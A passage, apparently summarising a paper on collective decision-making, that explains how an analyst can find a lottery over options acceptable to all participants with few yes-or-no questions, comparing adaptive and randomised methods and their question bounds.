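| Option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum required | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

None of the three options is acceptable to all three participants on its own. But a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent is worth 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 to the participants respectively, so they all accept it.

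To learn exactly which lotteries a participant accepts, the analyst first asks about each option by itself. The analyst then mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and uses repeated halving to find the probability at which the participant starts to accept the mixture. With m options, m − 1 of these probabilities are enough to determine the linear inequality that a lottery's probabilities must satisfy for the participant to accept it.

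The adaptive method learns these conditions only when it has to:

1. Propose a lottery that satisfies every condition learned so far. If there is none, stop, because no lottery is acceptable to everyone.
2. Ask the participants whose conditions are still unknown whether they accept it.
3. If they all accept, stop and recommend the lottery.
4. If someone rejects it, learn that person's condition and return to step 1.

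The next table gives the number of questions for n participants and m options, ignoring constant factors. All utilities and minimums are multiples of a small number ε.

| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Learn everyone's condition | nm log(1/ε) |
| Adaptive method, worst case | n² + nm log(1/ε) |
| Randomised method, on average | nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε) |
| Minimum for any method, worst case | n − min(n, m) + (min(n, m) − 1) log(1/ε) |

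The adaptive method can save many questions if the first few proposals are nearly acceptable, but in the worst case it saves none. The randomised method samples participants, learns their conditions and makes a proposal. It then gives more weight to people who reject the proposal, so they are more likely to be in the next sample. This method helps most when there are many participants and few options. With m = 5 options and n = 100,000 participants, m³ log n is about 1,400, so the method would have to learn only a small fraction of the conditions.

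The analyst can reduce the number of questions further by correctly predicting which participants are most demanding and checking them first. The adaptive method then takes about R(n + m log(1/ε)) questions, where R is the number of people whose conditions it has to learn. With a perfect order, R is 1. A bad order can add questions, but it cannot lead to a wrong result or increase the worst-case limit.

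The limit on precision is necessary. Suppose there are two options, and one participant accepts any lottery that gives the first option a probability of at least t, while the other accepts any that gives it at most t. Only a probability of exactly t satisfies both. If t can be any real number, no finite number of yes-or-no answers is guaranteed to find it.

If the decision must be unanimous, the analyst cannot recommend a lottery until everyone has answered at least one question, because anyone not yet asked could still reject it. If no lottery is acceptable to everyone, the conditions of at most m participants, possibly far fewer than the whole group, are enough to prove it, although the analyst may have to question many others to find those participants. The paper assumes that all answers are sincere, but someone who expects a better proposal after a rejection has a reason to turn down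 a lottery they find acceptable.
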